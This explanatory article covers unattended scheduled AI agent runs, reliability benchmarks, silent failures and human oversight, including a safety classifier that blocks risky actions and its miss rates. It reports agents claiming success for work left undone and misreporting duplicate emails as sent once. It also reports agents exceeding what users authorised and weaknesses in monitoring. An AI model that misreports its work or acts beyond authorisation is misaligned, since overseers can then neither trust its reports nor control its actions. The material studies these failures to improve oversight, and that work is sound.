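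The desktop app suits work that depends on uncommitted files. By default, each run uses the folder in its current state, so a nightly review includes any function an engineer left half-written that evening. She may want that, or she may get a list of faults she already knew about. A setting gives each run a separate working copy instead.

The app makes up for missed runs with a single catch-up run. This works well for reports. If the computer is off for six days, the user gets one briefing on the seventh morning instead of six stale ones. It works less well for records, because a task that logs one day's sales figures at each run would leave five gaps unless its prompt tells the agent to check which days are missing. The app also skips a run if the previous one is still in progress, and the task's history shows the reason.

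The cloud is the obvious choice for alert triage, because triaging an alert at 2:10 a.m. can't depend on an engineer's laptop being open. Of the three, only the cloud schedule can start a run when a monitoring tool sends a request.

Moving a schedule between the user's computer and the cloud can change when it runs. The cron expression `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. on weekdays, but the computer uses local time and the cloud uses UTC. In New York, 9 a.m. UTC is 4 or 5 a.m., depending on the season. Users who pick a preset such as "daily" avoid this because the form takes local time.

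None of the schedulers is exact. Cloud runs scheduled on the hour can start several minutes late, and most recurring prompts in an open session run late by up to half the interval, capped at thirty minutes. Anthropic staggers the starts so that thousands of jobs don't begin at once. The delay hardly matters for a morning summary, but a check that has to happen before a 9:15 meeting should be scheduled early enough to allow for it.

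Other vendors share much of this design. *Scheduled tasks*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar feature in the desktop version of its coding agent, Cortex Code. The user saves a prompt, each run starts a new chat session, and the app notifies the user when the run finishes. The computer must be awake with the app open. Like Anthropic's app, Snowflake's makes up only the most recent missed run of each task. The fresh start and the single catch-up run look like ordinary features of desktop schedulers.

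The vendors differ more in what they offer the program that starts a run. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes one address for starting a published ChatGPT agent and another for looking up a run. Anthropic's token can't read anything, so a monitoring tool that starts a routine can't use it to check whether the agent finished. The tool receives a link for a person to open.

### How many runs a user can have

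By November, Anthropic had replaced the daily caps from the launch with hourly limits, a separate one for each way of starting a run. Its documentation still listed a daily cap on 8 July. A routine can start up to 30 times an hour through requests from other programs, including any starts from the "Run now" button. All of an account's routines together can start up to 100 times an hour through such requests.

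In principle, one routine could now run 720 times a day. At launch, the most generous plan allowed a whole account 25 runs a day before extra charges. But customers could pay to exceed those daily caps, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell extra runs beyond the new hourly limits.

This matters most when events arrive in bursts, as alerts do. If a failing database sets off 45 alerts between two and three in the morning, 30 runs start, and Anthropic's server rejects the other 15 requests and returns the time when the limit resets. The monitoring tool has to keep those 15 alerts and send them again. GitHub events above their own hourly limit are lost, so a pull request opened in a busy hour may never get its automatic review.

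A support desk with 200 tickets a day could now give each ticket its own run if the tickets arrived evenly, at about eight an hour. If 40 arrived between nine and ten on a Monday morning, the desk would exceed the limit. A single hourly run could instead handle every waiting ticket, though replies would be slower.

Many users will probably use up their subscription's general usage allowance before they reach the hourly limits. Cloud runs draw on the same allowance as interactive sessions, so an engineer whose routines run all night may have less left for her own work in the morning. A run that reads half the repository uses far more of the allowance than one that labels a ticket. There is no separate charge for the machine. When the allowance runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until it resets, unless the customer has turned on usage credits and pays for the excess.

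## Reliability when nobody is watching

When a usage allowance runs out overnight, the next run doesn't start, and the routine's owner may not find out until she looks for the missing report. The harm depends on three things that people tend to group together as "reliability": the chance that one run succeeds, the chance that every run in a series succeeds, and the time until someone notices a failure. That delay rarely matters in a live session, where the person sees many failures within seconds, but for a routine it can matter more than the success rate.

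### Thirty nights in a row

If a nightly routine succeeds with probability *p* each time, and no run affects another, the chance that *k* runs in a row all succeed is *pᵏ*.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that 5 runs all succeed | Chance that 30 runs all succeed | Expected failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 0.3 |
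| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 0.03 |

An agent that gets a job right 95% of the time works well for an engineer who reads each result. If she schedules the job to run every night, the chance of a month without a failure is only about one in five. At 99%, the chance is about three in four.

The calculation assumes that each run succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is rarely true. A routine's runs share a prompt, a model, a set of accounts and a data source. If a colleague renames a column in the spreadsheet that the routine reads, that night's run may fail, and so may every later run until someone repairs the prompt. Two routines can therefore both succeed on 95% of nights over a year, though one fails on scattered nights and the other works for months and then fails 18 nights in a row. The second routine has more months without a failure than the table predicts, because its failures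 are concentrated in one month.

When a fault persists, the number of runs it spoils depends on how soon someone notices. In an invented example, one routine works for 99 nights on average before a fault appears, but the fault spoils 21 runs before anyone repairs it. A second routine works for only 19 nights on average, but its owner reads the result every morning, so each fault spoils one run. The first routine fails on 17.5% of nights and the second on 5%, even though the second works only about a fifth as long before each fault.

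### τ-bench and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for customer-service agents and a measure called *pass^k*, read as "pass hat k", which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up records and changes a database while following a written policy.

In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the final database shows the bottle's return and no other change, and if its replies contain both amounts. Checking only these results, whatever course the conversation takes, makes grading quick and objective but misses some faults. For example,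 an agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy and still passes.

To estimate pass^k, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the share of possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded, and average that share over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five trials, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code generation, where automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. It suits customer service less well, because a correct second attempt helps much less when the customer has already received the wrong refund.

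GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because some tasks are easier than others for a given agent, which can complete an easy task in all eight attempts and a hard one in none.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why one should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. They imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Squaring its average success rate of 35% gives 12%, but its true pass^2 is 19% because most of the repeated successes come from the easier tasks.

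A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a routine will be, because a routine usually repeats one kind of task. Suppose an agent always completes 19 of 20 tasks and always fails the other, for an average of 95%. A routine that repeated the failed task would fail every time it ran, while one that repeated any of the others would keep working as long as nothing changed.

The benchmark has had two successors, which Barres, one of the developers, dates to June 2025 and March 2026. The newer one includes a banking domain, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent has to find the bank's rules, and some of its own tools, in about 700 documents. GPT-5.2 had the best result on one attempt, 25.52%, and no configuration exceeded 13.40% for pass^4. When the researchers gave the agent the relevant documents, the best score was 39.69%, so search explains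 only part of the difficulty.

Scores on the banking tasks have risen since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%. Its leaderboard gives each model one overall score, which doesn't show how often the model would succeed four times in a row.

Other benchmarks now repeat their tasks. According to Ehrenberg (2026), the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench began running three trials per model and reporting pass^3 in July. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows with 20 trials per task. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average score, 66.50%, but its results range from 49.95% on booking tasks to 80.71% on retail tasks. A company choosing a model for a booking routine would learn more from the booking score than from the average.

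### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks may complete the same 60% every time or a different 60% on each run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that distinguishes these cases. They calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that approves three of five identical refund requests scores 0.04 on that task.

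Researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in a corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. They turned off deliberate randomness in word choice where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to small effects such as rounding and load on the vendor's servers. An engineer therefore can't make a routine repeatable just by keeping its prompt and settings the same.

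The researchers' overall score for agent reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The score also covers how well agents cope with disturbances and judge their own chances of success. Most models recovered well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Rewording is a minor problem for a nightly report, whose prompt stays the same, but it matters more for a routine that reads messages from customers, who may phrase the same request in many ways.

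Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, likewise reports that some lower-scoring models are much more consistent across repeated trials. Consistency isn't enough by itself, though. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, one agent with 73.8% accuracy scores 0.46 for consistency of outcome, while another with only 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69. The second agent fails more dependably. (The researchers have corrected a mistake in how an early draft stated this calculation, so scores on the March 2026 page are only a rough guide.)

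One objection to this work is that better models will solve the problem, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited because they used two benchmarks, a single agent program for each and only five runs per task, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Their finding of slow progress may not hold for the next generation, but the need to measure consistency separately doesn't depend on that finding.

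They also argue that the required standard depends on who acts on the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person catches many of the errors, but the same agent can be unacceptable for unattended work.

### Half the time or four times in five

Figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

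Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the length of a manageable task to a fifth or less. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the task length measured at 50% is a minimum and the true gap may be wider. Even the length measured at 80% is too long for a dependable routine. At that success rate, a job that runs every weekday has about a one-in-three chance of getting through a week without a failure.

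A time horizon also combines inconsistency between tasks with inconsistency between runs of the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that METR's original study didn't analyse variation across repeated runs. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from an agent that always completes the same half of them, or from one that completes each of them half the time. Only the first would suit a routine, and only if the routine's owner chose a task the agent always completes.

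### What a clean record proves

An engineer can measure her own routine instead of relying on a benchmark. If she checks *n* runs and finds no errors, then by the *rule of three* she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%.

The rule follows from the same multiplication as pass^k. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if the true error rate were above 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

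A month of nightly runs without an error is weak evidence that a routine is reliable, because 30 clean runs can't rule out an error rate as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 clean runs, or ten months of nights. Replaying old cases is faster, but replaying 15 support tickets 20 times each still tests only 15 different tickets. Milletarì and Kundu show the effect of such repetition in a simulation with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The standard error of the average success rate, a measure of its uncertainty, is 2.5 percentage points if all 400 runs are treated as separate tasks, but 7.3 points if the calculation accounts for there being only 20 tasks.

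A routine's track record also becomes weaker evidence when the underlying model changes. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's success rates on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training. The average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops are probably noise, but anyone whose routine depended on one of the 28 tasks would have reason to test it again despite the higher average.

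Before scheduling a job, it also helps to check how much the agent's steps vary between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing and reporting each measure separately. This makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards or hide a serious error in a good average. The rule of three has the same weakness as an average, because it bounds the error rate but not the damage one error can do.

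All of this assumes that someone recognises an error when it happens. A run that did nothing but reported success would count as clean.

### Silent failures

A *silent failure* is a run that does the wrong thing, or nothing, without alerting anyone. *Day 28｜交給 Claude 每天自動跑，怎麼確認它真的做完？* (roughly, "How do you confirm that Claude's daily run really finished?"; Marcus, 2026) describes one that lasted about three weeks. Marcus had scheduled Claude Code to check the health of a project every morning on his Windows computer. From 11 July 2026, every run failed because Windows was reading his script in the wrong text encoding. This turned the Chinese prompt into gibberish, so Claude received the equivalent of an empty message.

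The log recorded a failure every day, but Marcus believed he was using the check daily and learned of the failures only when he later looked through the log. In a live session, he would have seen Claude's puzzled reply on the first morning. The case shows that a correct log is no protection if nobody reads it, but it is one practitioner's account of one script, so it can't establish how common such cases are.

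The run log is often misleading. A cloud task's "Succeeded" status describes only how the session ended, so Anthropic warns users to read the transcript. The transcript shows blocked network requests, missing connector tools and work that Claude couldn't complete, even when the history counts the run as a success. Other labels can mislead too. A successful run's status changes to "Cancelled" if the owner archives its session.

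Marcus tested this by giving Claude a small nightly job, which was to find undelivered notifications and open a ticket for each one. In two runs he withheld permission to use the tools, and in two others he made the data source unavailable. Claude clearly reported that it hadn't completed the check, but all four runs ended with an exit code of 0, which signals success. A scheduler that reads only the exit code would have recorded all four as successful. He also ran the job 13 times in Claude's desktop app, which marked every run successful, even though one had read the wrong data, he had stopped another halfway, and a block he had set up had prevented four from doing anything.

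In these tasks, the agent appears to finish but doesn't produce the result. Routines also fail in other ways that rarely cause problems in live sessions.

Some runs never happen. Besides the GitHub events lost to hourly limits, a paused subscription puts scheduled tasks on hold until the owner turns them back on. Three of Marcus's ordinary desktop tasks ran 61 times between June and August. Ten of those runs failed, eight of them because he had reached his weekly usage limit, and one week his team got no report. In his later test, one run stopped to wait for approval, none of the following runs started, and the history didn't list them.

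Access can expire while the schedule continues. An Anthropic cloud task turns itself off if it loses its GitHub connection for more than 72 hours, and someone must then switch it back on as well as reconnect it. An engineer who returns from a two-week holiday and only renews the connection may wrongly assume that the task is working again.

A scheduled run's environment can change without causing an error. One of Marcus's scheduled reports repeated "1/12, same as yesterday" day after day when the true figure was already 2/12, because the agent was reading a branch of the repository that had stopped updating three days earlier. Each report was plausible on its own, so only someone who knew the real figure could have spotted the mistake.

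A run can also repeat what an earlier one did. Two notifications in Marcus's test data had failed to arrive, so there should have been two tickets. When he started a second run 30 seconds after the first, each run opened two and reported that there were no duplicates. Each report was accurate given the information available to that session, which didn't include what the other had done.

### Remedies and their limits

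The most direct remedy for tasks completed in form only is to check the outcome independently of the agent's account. Marcus counted tickets in the ticket service's records instead of relying on Claude's report. After another of his scheduled agents finished with an exit code of 0 and cost him money but produced no code, he added a rule that treats any run without a commit as failed. A short, ordinary script can apply such a rule every night.

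Such a check works only where a program can recognise the result. A program can count tickets or commits, but it can't easily tell whether a ticket describes the right problem. Osmani gives this kind of judgement to a second agent with different instructions, because the agent that wrote the code is too lenient with its own work. Even then, he regards "done" as an unproven claim. If both agents read the same out-of-date branch, the second may well confirm the first one's mistake. A person who reads a sample of the results may notice the mistake, but the reading takes some of the time the routine was supposed to save.

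An independent check doesn't help if it never runs, so the owner also needs an alert when an expected result is absent, whether because a run was missed or because access expired. A separate timer could look for a valid report at 9 a.m. and message her if it finds none. This would probably have alerted Marcus on 11 July, provided it looked for the report itself and not just a new line in the log. The timer should not run on the routine's own computer, because a power cut would then stop both.

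Absence alerts are hard to use with routines that often have nothing to report. If the agent sends nothing when all is well, its owner can't tell a normal run from a broken one. Marcus recommends another team's solution, which records whether everything is normal, there is a problem, or the check itself failed. That team's dashboard also shows how many runs started in the past 24 hours. Someone still has to receive the alerts and act on them, and if a timer often raises false alarms, people will soon read its alerts as rarely as they read the log.

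Repeated actions need a different remedy, which is to make each action *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marcus set up his ticket service to recognise a ticket by its order number and type of fault, so that a second request returned the existing ticket. The two overlapping runs then produced two tickets instead of four.

A lock, which prevents a run from starting while another is in progress, also kept the total at two in that test, but it only prevents overlap. Claude's desktop app has this protection built in, yet Claude opened 12 tickets for the same two notifications over the 13 runs. Marcus concludes that a routine needs both protections, and that they belong outside the agent. He tried most of these set-ups only once, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact counts.

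Choosing what counts as "the same" action takes some judgement. If the ticket service matched on the order number alone, it would discard a second, unrelated fault on the same order, but if it matched on the full text of the ticket, it would accept a duplicate with slightly different wording. Some outside services don't check for duplicates. In another experiment, Marcus interrupted Claude at the third email of a batch and started a new session. Claude sent the first three again and reported that it had sent each one once. To prevent this, the program that sends the emails has to keep its own list of those it has already sent.

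A spending cap limits the cost of a fault that nobody has noticed. When Marcus's data source was down, Claude reported the problem accurately in every run, but the scheduler kept starting new runs and he kept paying for them. He added a rule that stops the routine after two consecutive runs fail to get data and leaves a note for a person. He also advises specifying the model, because his daily check once moved to the most expensive one when the default changed.

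A spending cap can stop useful work as well as waste. Marcus's weekly usage limit, which worked as a crude cap, kept his team from getting its report. A cap also does little to limit the harm a run can cause, since sending one wrong email costs almost nothing. It can also stop runs without anyone noticing. After Marcus's stop rule blocked the four desktop runs, the app's history listed all four as successful, so without a separate alert he could have kept believing the job was running every night.

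## Approvals, interruptions and questions

Stop rules and spending caps can end a bad run without anyone judging what the agent is doing. A person who is present can use her own judgment to affect the run in three ways. She can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, or answer a question the agent has stopped to ask. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, lists all three for Claude Code.

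The program shows an approval prompt when a rule requires one, and the agent asks a question when it is unsure. The person only has to respond to these, but to interrupt, she has to be watching and spot the problem herself.

Of approvals, interruptions and questions, interruptions are the first to be lost when nobody is present. An engineer who is awake can open a cloud run and stop it, but she has no particular reason to look. Approval prompts and questions can remain in a weaker form, as messages that wait until someone reads them. Some settings can also remove them by letting a second model decide on the actions or by encouraging the agent to continue without asking.

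### How people oversee Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use these forms of oversight. Anthropic analyzed whole Claude Code sessions, which show how long the agent worked, when it asked a question and when the user interrupted. It also analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. These calls cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions and had to judge each one by its immediate context. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the underlying data, so Claude classified it and the researchers checked the results against internal data where possible.

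Experienced users approved fewer individual actions. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

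Anthropic interprets both trends as a single change of method. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also offers two other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved every action only because they hadn't changed the setting. Anthropic reversed that default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, so the 20% figure probably doesn't describe new users today.

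Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. The interruption rate therefore shows that people are paying some attention, but not how many mistakes they miss.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models explain only part of it, and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their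 hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

In 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The low rate of questions surprised the researchers, who don't explain it. The two results may differ because the *SWE-chat* developers are early adopters who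 chose to log their work, and because their sessions are mostly later than Anthropic's.

Baumann and colleagues also counted milder corrections, where the user lets Claude finish and then tells it what is wrong. These followed about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, users objected in about half of all turns. A routine normally gets no such correction until someone opens its session, so its result is comparable to the first attempt in a live session.

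In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words, such as a message the agent is moderating, without that person steering the work. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

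Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This percentage counts individual actions rather than whole jobs. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make dozens of edits before it does anything permanent. By contrast, a routine that replies to support tickets takes an irreversible step every time it sends an answer.

All of the study's session data come from interactive use, so its figures for auto-approval, interruptions, questions and turn length do not describe routines. The API sample probably includes some unattended work. The most autonomous groups of calls included regular system health checks and automatic meeting reminders, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone was supervising them. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, all of them also interactive.

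Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from other companies and comes closer to unattended work. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But Jellyfish ends a turn when a person does something, so long turns may show little human activity partly by definition. It also hasn't separated the sessions by how they started. Some of the long turns it examined were mostly spent waiting for automated tests, and in one, an agent ran a check every ten minutes.

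### Does anyone need to approve each step?

Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its publications don't lay out the case in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. People approve nearly everything.
2. Approval therefore catches few mistakes.
3. Oversight requires only that a person can intervene when it matters.
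4. A person can still do that when the agent works without step-by-step approval.

If all four are true, approving each step is unnecessary.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the share as 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Claude usually presents a plan before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about what she wants, while permission prompts can arrive by the dozen during the work. People may well review carefully if the agent asks them rarely and about something they care about.

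If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers miss dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the approval fatigue that Osmani described.

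These testers worked in a specially built environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting her company's database would probably do better, though the study can't show by how much. The company was testing its own product, too. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who used it may have done different work or been more or less careful than the others.

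The second premise is therefore probably right for routine prompts late in a long session. This also changes the earlier comparison of afternoon and night runs, which assumed that an engineer stops 75% of the agent's mistakes. If she only clicks through prompts and catches mistakes at the same rate as the testers, a mistake with a 4% chance of happening gets through in about 3.5% of afternoon runs, which is hardly better than at night.

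The third premise comes almost directly from Anthropic, which describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". This is reasonable for a file edit, because the user can undo it ten minutes later. But she has to stop an email to a customer or a deletion in a live database before it happens, and an approval prompt lets her see it in time. The premise therefore supports removing most prompts but keeping those for irreversible actions. At the average rate of 0.8%, a job with 125 tool calls would produce about one such prompt, and she might read it as carefully as she reads a plan.

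Anthropic accepts part of this and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the result before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, being able to intervene may not help someone much if they can't tell that anything is wrong.

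### Watching a machine that usually works

The fourth premise holds only if someone is present, notices the problem in time and understands it well enough to act. Psychologists studied this long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered process plants and aircraft, where designers had automated the normal work and left a human operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. She argued that this could make the operator's job harder, because automation removed only the easy parts.

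Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, someone clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time can do so without noticing what they're approving.

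The other difficulty is that the person asked to approve an action may not know what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must decide with very little information. An engineer who gets an approval request on her phone at 2:40 a.m. is in that position. She has to find out what the agent has already changed and why before she can judge whether it should replace a configuration file, so if she answers in ten seconds, she is probably not exercising much judgement.

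Later researchers call part of this problem *automation complacency*. In the definitions that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises, a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system checks it less often than she should, and as a result misses a failure or responds badly. Both experts and novices do this, and they are more likely to when the system is highly reliable. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* adds that operators who have only been supervising may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

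This research may not fully apply to AI agents. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators who place too much trust in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. Coding agents fail far more often, which probably helps somewhat to keep their users alert. In one experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

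Taking over from a coding agent is also easier in one respect, because the user can usually stop it and read the transcript at her own pace, whereas a chemical process continues while the operator thinks. So the fourth premise is roughly true in live sessions. People do step in, though someone supervising a 45-minute turn is probably less attentive by the end than at the start.

In an unattended run the premise is false, because nobody can intervene. The argument may justify turning off most approval prompts while an engineer keeps an eye on the session, but it doesn't justify the same settings once she has gone to bed. Some other safeguard has to replace her, either limits set beforehand or a later review of the results, though a review comes too late to stop an email from being sent.

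### A second model in place of the person

Auto mode is Anthropic's main replacement for a person answering permission prompts. Anthropic built it mainly for users who would otherwise turn permission checks off. It normally allows reading files and editing project files without review, since people can inspect the edits later through version control. A second model, the *classifier*, checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

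The classifier evaluates what an action would do in practice and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on the team's shared server. The classifier excludes the agent's own explanations so a persuasive justification doesn't influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

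In the failing payment test example, the agent could probably still delete the test, because that is an edit inside the project. But auto mode should stop it from releasing the change to customers, because Anthropic lists production deployments among the actions that the mode blocks by default.

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates from three tests. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it didn't belong. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user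 had consented to.

Newer tests found lower miss rates. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The tests used different material, so they don't show that real-world misses have fallen by the same amount.

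Even a false-block rate of 0.4% can disrupt an unattended run, which may contain many actions. If the classifier reviews 100 harmless actions and its errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that it blocks at least one. Usually the only consequence is a retry. In a live session, the user can also clear some blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a forced update. An unattended run lacks this option because the saved prompt can't count as consent.

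Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who approve every action carefully. But a routine running at 2 a.m. usually has nobody available to do that, so the realistic alternative is no review of individual actions. Auto mode may therefore add more protection to overnight runs than to daytime sessions, even though nobody is there overnight to notice what it misses.

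### When a run can stop and wait

Anthropic originally documented runs as having no approval prompts. As late as July 2026, it told users that Claude could even write through any included connector without asking. By November, Anthropic was describing runs that can stop and wait for an answer.

A run may stop because the user has written an *ask rule*, which always requires a person's approval for certain actions. It may also stop because the classifier keeps blocking the agent. Anthropic says the run stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

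An ask rule lets a user require approval only for the few actions she wouldn't want to discover afterwards. An accounting routine could prepare all its entries overnight and wait for her approval before submitting them. But a routine that used to continue on its own may now stop at a prompt she didn't expect.

Other ways of running Claude Code handle this differently. In print mode, where there may be nobody to ask, Claude Code skips an action after repeated blocks and the agent keeps working. In the earlier version that Anthropic described, the whole process stopped instead. On a user's own machine, the `dontAsk` setting refuses every action that would need approval, as well as the agent's tool for asking the user questions. A run with this setting never waits for the user, but it may finish with part of the job undone.

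### Guess, wait or abandon the task

An agent that needs a decision from a person at 2 a.m. can guess, wait for an answer or abandon the task. Auto mode makes guessing more likely. Anthropic says it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks questions when the prompt explicitly relies on them. An owner who wants the agent to stop at a particular decision should therefore say so in the prompt.

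Guessing is better on average than waiting when (1 − *q*)*W* is less than *D*, where *q* is the probability that the agent guesses correctly, *W* is the loss from a wrong guess and *D* is the loss from waiting. As an invented example, suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the engineer loses two hours if it waits until morning. If she would need one hour to correct a wrong guess in a draft, the expected loss from guessing is six minutes, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess would send a mistaken email to hundreds of customers and take 100 hours to put right, the expected loss is ten hours, so the agent should wait. An agent may estimate *q* poorly, so the owner shouldn't leave this calculation to the agent when *W* is large.

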